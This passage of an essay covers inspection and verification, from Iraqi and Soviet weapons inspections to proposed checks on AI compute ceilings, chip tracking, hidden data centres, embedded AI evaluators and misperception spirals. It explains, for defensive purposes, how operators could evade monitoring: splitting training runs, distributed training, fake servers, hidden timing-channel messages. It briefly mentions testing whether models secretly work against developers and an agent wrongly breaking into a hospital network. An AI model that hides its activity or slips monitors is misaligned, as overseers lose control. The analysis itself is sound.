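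Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to keep AI out of the same position by making military systems recognisable, for example with separate hardware, isolated networks or technical markers. Marked systems would be easier to check, but a government that wanted to cheat could leave the markers off.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. The IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, carried out the inspections. In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining weapons with no inspectors present, which later made it very hard to prove they were gone.

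*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq did not simply confess because new admissions made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions, though continued denial also kept them in place. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) gives the example of a filament-winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Declaring it would only have made them ask what else was missing. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led the nuclear weapons programme, recalled that "one cover-up led to another".

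In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, which exposed much of what Iraq had hidden about its biological weapons. Saddam then ordered full cooperation, but according to a Belfer Center summary of Braut-Hegghammer's work, Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. She thinks this was partly because the leadership could not reliably control its subordinates. Foreign governments mistook the officials' behaviour for Saddam's policy.

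#### What Saddam was protecting

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections mainly to keep Saddam alive. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security service that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, his officials discuss the danger to the regime.

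A more common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. In 2004 he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, citing a study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for a deliberate bluff and plenty against it. Iraq also publicly insisted that it had no banned weapons, which would have undermined such a bluff. But even without bluffing, Saddam could have wanted to hide Iraq's military weakness from Iran, which would have given him another reason to keep inspectors out.

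Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The obstruction was weak evidence, because a dictator who had disarmed but feared a coup would have blocked many of the same visits.

#### Would full access have prevented the war?

Iraq had good reason to doubt that cooperation would be rewarded. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The next year Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, argues that the chief obstacle to full openness was the difficulty of convincing Baghdad that the sanctions could ever end.

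Coe and Vaynman think that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and there would have been no war, if inspections had not endangered the regime. Whether war would have been avoided depends on what the United States wanted. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Stieb (2023) divides scholars into those who think it invaded to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism, and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Proof of disarmament could have removed the first motive but not the second. An article on the academic blog Duck of Minerva adds that the Bush administration was already convinced that Iraq was developing weapons, so there may have been no uncertainty for inspectors to resolve.

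Events in the final months before the war support the doubters. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, entered palaces and found no active weapons programme, but the United States invaded in March 2003 before they had finished. Better access might have changed American policy in the mid-1990s, but by 2003 it was probably too late.

### The Soviet biological programme

Iraq still appeared to be armed after it had largely disarmed. The Soviet Union claimed to have no biological weapons programme while running the largest in the world. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided for no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but many people in the Soviet programme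 thought his announcement was a trick and believed their work was keeping up with a secret American effort.

Western governments suspected Soviet cheating, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They did not know how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. After private protests from London and Washington, the Soviet government agreed to an exchange of visits.

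In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts used up time with long speeches and meals, and kept the visitors out of some laboratories. The team still found a chamber that seemed suited to testing germ weapons with explosives, and a scientist at another site mentioned work on smallpox, which his superiors then denied. That December a Soviet team visited four American sites. It included Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who had helped to hide the Soviet programme and sincerely believed that the United States had an offensive programme too. The visit convinced him that it did not, and he resigned soon afterwards, but the visit did not settle his government's policy.

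President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another's teams, with protection for commercial secrets, and to work out rules for military sites later. Teams visited civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, including plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The process broke down over military laboratories. Russia wanted equally wide access to Western military sites, the three governments never agreed on rules, and Western inspectors never entered Russia's main military biological facilities.

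Russia may have been hiding violations, but even an innocent defence ministry would have had reason to object to inspection. A laboratory that develops protection against anthrax has to handle anthrax, and its records show which attacks that protection cannot yet stop. The United States raised a similar objection in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly because the system might expose defence and business secrets.

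### Ways to show less

#### Managed access and shrouding

In managed access, the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see once they are at the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets out how this works in a challenge inspection:

1. The host identifies what it needs to protect. It may remove confidential papers, log off computers and cover equipment.
2. If it does not want to open every room, it can let the inspectors choose some at random.
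3. It can limit chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled substances are present, so that the results do not reveal a commercial recipe.
4. If it still refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way.

Inspectors regularly visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The IAEA's additional protocols also allow managed access. In February 1998, the UN agreed with Iraq that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites, and the inspectors entered them that spring. Inspections still ended in December after disputes over other sites. Managed access also could not resolve Iraq's doubt that the sanctions would end.

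*Shrouding* means covering an object so that inspectors can count or measure it without seeing its design. The warhead counts under New START worked this way. The cover must fit closely enough that it cannot hide a second warhead.

#### Instruments with information barriers

A detector that can confirm a container holds a plutonium warhead can also reveal details of the warhead's design. An *information barrier* is hardware and software that keeps the measurement inside the instrument and shows only a green or red light. The two sides first agree on a test, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The instrument then measures the object, shows whether it passed and erases the data. The mass limit has to stay fixed, because inspectors who could keep changing it would soon work out the exact mass.

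The host must be sure that the instrument does not leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that the host has not rigged it to give a false pass. One solution is for the host to supply six identical instruments. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other five apart. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors will find at least one, provided that they can recognise tampering. If it has rigged only one, they have a one-in-six chance of using it.

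American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. Britain and Norway built another, and in 2009 they used a mock weapon to rehearse dismantling a warhead. Inspectors have not yet used an information barrier under any treaty to confirm that a warhead is genuine. The INF sensors only had to distinguish between missile types, which is easier.

#### Proving that a warhead is genuine

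If inspectors tested only for plutonium, a state could show them a lump of plutonium and keep the real warhead. Comparing the object with a known warhead is more convincing, but an ordinary comparison would record the secret design. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method based on *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

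Neutrons pass through the object to detectors behind it. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 700 reach another. Before the test, the host secretly loads the first detector with 700 counts and the second with 300. With a genuine warhead, both end up at about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. If a fake lets 500 neutrons reach each detector, the totals are about 1,200 and 800, and the inspectors know something is wrong.

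The host might try to load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the object and which on a known warhead. A set prepared for the fake would give the wrong reading on the known warhead, so the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round but only about 3% in five. The inspectors could get the known warhead by picking one at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence. In 2016 researchers at Princeton tested the method on metal cubes, but nobody has used it under a treaty.

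#### Third-party inspectors

Coe and Vaynman point out that third-party inspectors would eliminate the trade-off if both sides trusted them to report cheating and keep everything else confidential. UNSCOM lost that trust partly because many of its inspectors were on loan from national governments. Employing inspectors directly makes spying harder, but a government may still disbelieve their findings. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, employed its own staff, but American critics then attacked its head, Hans Blix. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, cites one commentator who called him a liar and anti-American.

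| Method | Used under a treaty or UN mandate | Only demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Chemical and nuclear inspections, and Iraq's presidential sites | |
| Shrouding | Warhead counts under New START | |
| Agreed instruments without an information barrier | Missile checks under the INF Treaty | |
| Instruments with an information barrier | | Los Alamos in 2000, and the British and Norwegian project |
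| Zero-knowledge warhead comparison | | Laboratory test on metal cubes in 2016 |
| Third-party inspectors | The IAEA, the chemical weapons inspectorate, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC | |

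## Inspecting AI developers and data centres

Suppose two rival governments agree that nobody in either country may use more than 5 × 10^26 operations to train a single AI model. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total for a model is its *training compute*. Leading models need so much compute that developers train them on thousands of specialised chips. Only a few factories can make these chips, and they use a great deal of electricity when running. Many proposals for limiting AI by treaty rely on chips and electricity because outsiders can observe them more easily than algorithms.

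Some laws already use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Governments that fear each other need evidence they can check, but regulators in Europe, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that developers report themselves (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

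### Declaring chips and checking the count

Each government would first declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Its rival could compare the declaration with the number of chips factories have made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site because there are so few suppliers.

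Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained. Even a 0.5 per cent error in the world total would be about 100,000 chips, enough for a very large secret project.

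Inspectors would then visit the declared sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that American officials or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year to enforce export controls. It suggests that they could also support an international agreement. The operator sends an inventory and a map of the racks in advance, and the inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the inventory.

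If an operator has declared 100,000 chips but has moved 10,000 of them elsewhere and replaced them with dummies, inspectors who check 30 chips at random have a 96% chance of finding a dummy. If it has instead taken the 10,000 a few at a time from sites holding ten million chips in total, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for a similar chance.

Inspectors also have to recognise fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone, and the inspectors were meant to see non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment runs and to check the credentials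 of everyone who shows them around.

Between visits, inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 600 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method cannot locate a chip stored in a warehouse, but a chip that stops responding gives inspectors a reason to visit. Inspectors could also ask the operator to send back particular chips at short notice, which would be difficult if the operator had sold them. Video tours are cheaper than visits, but an operator might fake them with AI.

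### Searching for undeclared sites

Honest counts at declared sites do not rule out a hidden one. To see how large a hidden site would have to be, assume that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and that a training run makes use of 40% of this. A cluster of 10,000 chips then performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and reaches the ceiling after

5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

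or about four years. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about five months.

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach the ceiling | What outsiders might see if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 5 months | Cooling equipment on an industrial scale |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 years | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 40 years | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
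| 100 | 0.1 MW | 400 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so data centres need cooling equipment, which usually makes them recognisable. Infrared cameras can also detect the heat itself. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody has tried to hide them. They rely on a single study, in which a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

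Electricity records can also give inspectors a list of sites to check, because a data centre uses about the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the American government has identified 137 such mines in the United States alone. The records therefore cannot show that a site is training AI.

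At this ceiling, a site too small for satellites to detect would need decades to break the rule. A concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips is more difficult, and Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule one out. An operator might put the chips inside a factory that already has large cooling plants and a heavy power supply. If the site had 10,000 chips, the rival would have up to four years in which an employee might reveal it or satellite images might show signs of it. With 100,000 chips, the rival would have five months, which might leave no time to respond, although a site that large is much harder to hide.

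Tracking new chips makes it easier to search for hidden clusters. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a hidden cluster can contain only chips that its owner did not declare when the agreement began, and the owner cannot easily replace them when they fail. The search therefore matters most at the start of an agreement.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

The ceiling is meant to stop anyone from building models above a certain level of ability. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. A cheat with 10,000 chips could wait 16 months for better methods and then complete an equivalent run in 11 months, finishing in a little over two years instead of four. After about three and a half years, a run of 10^25 operations would achieve what 5 × 10^26 achieve today, and 10,000 chips could complete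 it in a month.

To maintain the same protection, the two governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each reduction would make smaller hidden clusters dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. On the assumptions above, secret clusters would take the following times to reach these limits.

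| Ceiling in operations | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^24 | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |

A ceiling of 10^24 is the strictest but the hardest to enforce, because inspectors would have to find clusters that are hard to tell apart from a hospital's air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of verification.

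A cheat may not need one large site. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on computers spread across continents and joined by ordinary internet connections. One such project exchanged data between its sites only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether the method works for the largest models, which have far more parameters. If it does, a cheat could divide 100,000 chips among a hundred small sites, none of which would look unusual from above.

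Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a compute ceiling may slow progress less than its designers hope. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. A ceiling might still have slowed Anthropic, since larger training runs also contribute to progress. But inspectors who monitored only the growth of training runs would have missed the acceleration.

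### Checking what declared chips computed

A site with 100,000 declared chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 useful operations in a year, enough for two and a half runs at the ceiling. Its operator might declare one such run and say that the chips spent the rest of the year on *inference* (running finished models to answer users' requests). Inspectors then need evidence that the run was no larger than declared and that the chips spent the rest of the time on inference.

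The easiest evidence to collect is the data cloud companies already record for billing, such as chip-hours, power use and network traffic. Training and inference produce different patterns in these records. Ansari reports that programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where the operator was not trying to hide it. An operator could hide training by disguising the pattern or dividing the work into smaller jobs. BLOOM, a 2022 model, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, which a developer could in principle have reported as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

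#### Repeating part of the work

A more demanding check is to repeat some of the declared computation. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and gives inspectors a *hash* of each copy, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. The hash does not reveal what the file contains, but any change to the file changes the hash, so the operator cannot alter the copies afterwards without the inspectors noticing.

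The inspectors later choose some stretches of training at random, and a computer cluster that both sides trust repeats them from the saved copies. If the operator has falsified 10% of the stretches, repeating 30 gives a 96% chance of catching at least one of them. If a training run at the ceiling consists of 1,000 stretches, repeating 30 would occupy 10,000 chips for about six weeks. The trusted cluster would therefore be a large data centre, and the two governments would have to agree on who runs it.

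#### Recording what goes in and out

Repeating a declared run does not reveal an undeclared one on the same chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to detect undeclared runs by recording all data that enters or leaves the data centre.

1. A device on every cable to the outside world computes hashes of the traffic.
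2. The operator stores the original data, and the inspectors receive only the hashes.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a closed verification facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same results.

If the operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles.

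The device is meant to stop an operator from sending a secretly trained model out of the data centre, or from passing off its answers as those of a declared model, though it would not stop the secret training itself. It also has to block hidden messages, such as a code in the timing of data packets. It works only if nobody can lay an unmonitored cable, so inspectors would still have to watch the building. AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could hide information in them.

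#### Inference and later training

Developers can make a model more capable after its main training run. Adapting it to a new task, known as fine-tuning, usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. A developer can also train a model to just below an agreement's compute limit, then enlarge it and continue training, or use a large model's answers to train a smaller one. An agreement that counted only the first run would miss this later training, so inspectors would have to add up the compute at every stage and decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

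A model can solve harder problems without further training if it reasons for longer before it answers, or produces many answers and picks the best. Two countries could therefore both respect the ceiling while one used far more inference than the other, for instance to automate its AI research. If the rivals fear that, they will also need a rule about inference, but Ansari finds no comprehensive scheme for governing it yet.

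#### Protecting weights and customer data

Operators have good reason to fear these checks, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and a data centre's records contain its customers' private messages. Inspectors need to see very little of this if they only count chips, but verifying what the chips compute could expose all of it.

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the inspectors never see the original data. The cable that carries hashes to them passes through a passive optical splitter, which sends the operator a copy of the signal. The operator can therefore confirm that only the expected hashes are leaving, and neither side has to trust a processor the other built. The design resembles the information barriers for warheads.

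The weights and messages still have to go to the verification facility, which would become an obvious target for spies. Cankaya and colleagues leave the facility's security to others, but an operator might refuse the whole scheme if nobody can guarantee that the facility is secure.

#### What inspectors could use now

Ansari graded 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use. The table mostly follows those grades.

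| Task | Usable now | Needs engineering work | Still research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare and count chips | Site inspections, trade records | A registry of chips, location checks by reply time | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Find undeclared sites | Satellite images and power records for large sites | Power records that can identify AI training | Reliable detection of small or concealed sites |
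| Check what chips computed | Billing records, and recognition of training where the operator cooperates | Recognition of training that an operator tries to disguise | Counters on chips, partial repetition of training, hashed records of all traffic |

The bottom row is the weakest, and a ceiling on training compute depends on it most. A chip with a tamper-resistant counter could report how many operations it had performed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such counters, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Existing H100 chips already count operations, but their counters are designed for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A device that records traffic might be quicker to develop. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few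 months.

Hardware does not have to be impossible to break. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably open a chip and alter it, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical, and inspectors could look for the damage. Ansari is more worried about a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip of that type.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites, where they argue that inspectors can prevent violations because, as a last resort, they can have the power cut off. Cutting the power would remove any doubt about compliance, but it would also stop all the permitted work, so it does not solve the problem of verifying a ceiling on training compute. It does suggest that governments could check some other commitments sooner. Inspectors can already verify that a site is switched off, or that it holds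 no more than a certain number of chips, without knowing what the chips have computed. Two governments that wanted an agreement in 2026 would do better to limit chips than training compute, and could add a compute ceiling once they had the tools to check it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Competing developers can admit outsiders by private contract, without waiting for a treaty or new chips. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies as a first step towards slowing the industry down. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Both promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators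 lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

#### Anthropic

In October Anthropic let in six METR employees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that even METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work.

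METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in a few defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing part of Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

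METR relies on donations and takes no payment for these assessments, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic also chose METR, which limits METR's independence more seriously than this support does.

METR's November study of the pace of Anthropic's research shows how redactions work in practice. The study was separate from the new programme but involved a similar degree of access for about 11 weeks. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's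 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the work was speeding up. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published either criticism.

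#### OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms of the agreements, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, vary a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
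| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

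Apollo Research's assessors can see some of OpenAI's unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment. OpenAI may ask Apollo for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine is an essential part of the agreement.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the objection matches the published terms. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors are there only briefly and cannot read staff's internal messages, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI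 keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

Even generous access is of limited use without enough people to analyse the material. When METR and another group investigated OpenAI earlier in the year, they had six days on site and so much to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

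#### The White House accord and Illinois's audit law

In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a promise to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls, and presents its four November agreements as part of keeping that commitment. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

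As either company describes the accord, a signatory could keep its promise by hiring an auditor of its choice and showing the report only to its directors. The accord may lead companies to find more of their own mistakes, but it gives competitors little reassurance unless the auditors' access and findings become public.

Illinois, by contrast, has an audit law for AI developers. A company cannot drop a legally required audit when it becomes inconvenient, as it could a pledge. But competitors may learn very little from an audit that satisfies a regulator. If auditors check whether a developer follows its own written safety policy, a developer with an undemanding policy can pass while racing as fast as it can. Competitors also have to receive the result in a form they believe, and a state law does not bind developers that operate entirely outside the state's jurisdiction.

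### Which findings would reassure a rival

The public mostly wants to know whether a model is dangerous, and a regulator wants to know whether the company has obeyed the rules. A competitor considering a slowdown also needs to know whether the other company will do the same. Embedded evaluators have so far worked mostly on dangerous behaviour and safeguards. METR's November study did measure the pace of development, but it found that Anthropic had been speeding up, and an accurate report of that gives a worried competitor another reason to race.

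It would be more reassuring to learn that a company had kept within an agreed limit on training compute, had run no undeclared training, or had held back a valuable model after it failed a safety test. Anthropic treats compute and training details as commercially sensitive, so it probably would not publish the figures, but an evaluator could report whether the company had stayed below the limit without giving the number. METR, which says it has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, could apply the same test at each of them. Competitors would have more reason to believe the answer if they had jointly chosen an evaluator that none of them could dismiss. They would also have to agree on the limit beforehand, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not asked their evaluators to check compliance with any such agreement.

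A rival government would need stronger evidence. China had no part in choosing METR or Apollo Research, which both depend on American companies for access, and it could reasonably doubt that they would expose a secret American military project. An evaluator inside one company also cannot see what happens in a government data centre. China would have better reason to trust its own satellite images, serial numbers its own inspectors had checked, or a repeated computation on a cluster it helped to run. Embedded evaluators could still give it useful warnings, because an American organisation that publicly contradicts an American company is more believable than the company's own assurances.

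## Warning a rival about accidents and incidents

A rival can mistake an accident for an attack even when inspectors have confirmed that everyone is keeping an agreement. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, breaks into a foreign hospital's network because its developer set up a test badly. The government there sees an intrusion from a rival country but doesn't know about the test. A warning channel would let the developer's government explain before the other side retaliates.

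### How one mistake can last

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also model two players who meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. As in the single encounter described earlier, the second player responds to what it sees and may mistake restraint for racing, but never racing for restraint. Each player's type stays the same, and each player does what is best for it in the current round.

Suppose each player starts with a 10% suspicion that the other is greedy, and restraint looks hostile 5% of the time. One hostile-looking move then raises the second player's suspicion to

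0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69%.

To see whether this ends cooperation, suppose the first-mover advantage is 0.5 and the loss from holding back alone is 1. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas, a security seeker opens a round with restraint only if its suspicion is below 47%. It responds to a hostile-looking move with restraint only if it thinks the chance that the rival really raced is below 33%. At 69%, it races in both situations.

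The outcome depends on whether the first player knows that its rival misread the move. If it knows, it understands why the rival has started to race and doesn't take this as a sign of greed. It shows restraint again at its next turn, and the rival has a 95% chance of seeing this correctly. A greedy player never shows restraint in this model, so once the rival sees restraint clearly, it knows the first player isn't greedy. Two security seekers therefore always return to peace eventually, usually after a single round in which both race.

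If the first player does not know, it simply sees its rival race in the second round. The rival might be greedy, it might have misread the first round, or the first player might be misreading the second. The chance of at least one error in two rounds is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the first player's suspicion rises to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0975) = 53%.

This is above 47%, so it races in the third round. Its rival learns nothing from that, because even a security seeker would race by now, and neither player ever tries restraint again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "spiral" for a long conflict that grows out of a single error and "trap" for a spiral that never ends.

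If the second player had seen the first round correctly, it would have known for certain that its rival was a security seeker and would have recognised later hostility as the result of a mistake. Explanations are therefore most valuable early in a relationship, before either side has a record of restraint to set against a bad incident. Between real governments, even a good record loses some value over time because leaders and aims change.

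In a third version of the model, which produces cycles, each player remembers only the last move it saw, much as new officials may know that relations are bad but not why. The longer a conflict could have been going on, the more chances there were for an accident to start it, so conflict becomes weaker evidence that the rival is hostile. After three rounds the chance of at least one error is 14%, suspicion has fallen to 44%, and the player whose turn it is tries restraint again. Peace then lasts until the next error. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought civil wars in 1851, 1854 and several times afterwards, with peace in between. In 1948 mobs rioted after the murder of a Liberal leader. The Conservatives took the riots for a Liberal move against them, and the war that followed lasted until the parties agreed to share power in 1957.

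### Why fewer errors are not enough

If restraint looks hostile only 2.5% of the time, a hostile-looking move raises suspicion from 10% to 82%, rather than to 69%, because error is a less likely explanation. Better sensors therefore make misreadings rarer but each one more damaging.

In the version with short memories, this cancels much of the benefit. The table shows how often two security seekers try restraint again regardless of what they last saw, and how often at least one of them races.

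| Initial suspicion | Error rate | Fresh attempt at restraint | Rounds in which at least one side races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Every 3 rounds | 9.7% |
| 10% | 2.5% | Every 5 rounds | 7.3% |
| 5% | 5% | Every 2 rounds | 7.4% |
| 5% | 2.5% | Every 3 rounds | 4.9% |

Halving the error rate alone reduces conflict by only a quarter. With an initial suspicion of 10%, the share of hostile rounds approaches about 6%, not zero, as errors become extremely rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that governments should reduce mistrust and misperception together. They also think that international organisations may do the most good by helping states recognise each other's misperceptions, because peace can then return instead of states staying trapped in conflict.

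An explanation can do this for a single incident if a security seeker is more likely than a greedy rival to give it. If the security seeker is four times as likely to give it, the explanation lowers the 69% to 36%. In the example above, that is low enough for the injured government to show restraint in the next round, but slightly too high to prevent retaliation in this one. A government with better sensors starts from 82%, so to reach the same 36% it would need an explanation that a security seeker is eight times as likely to give.

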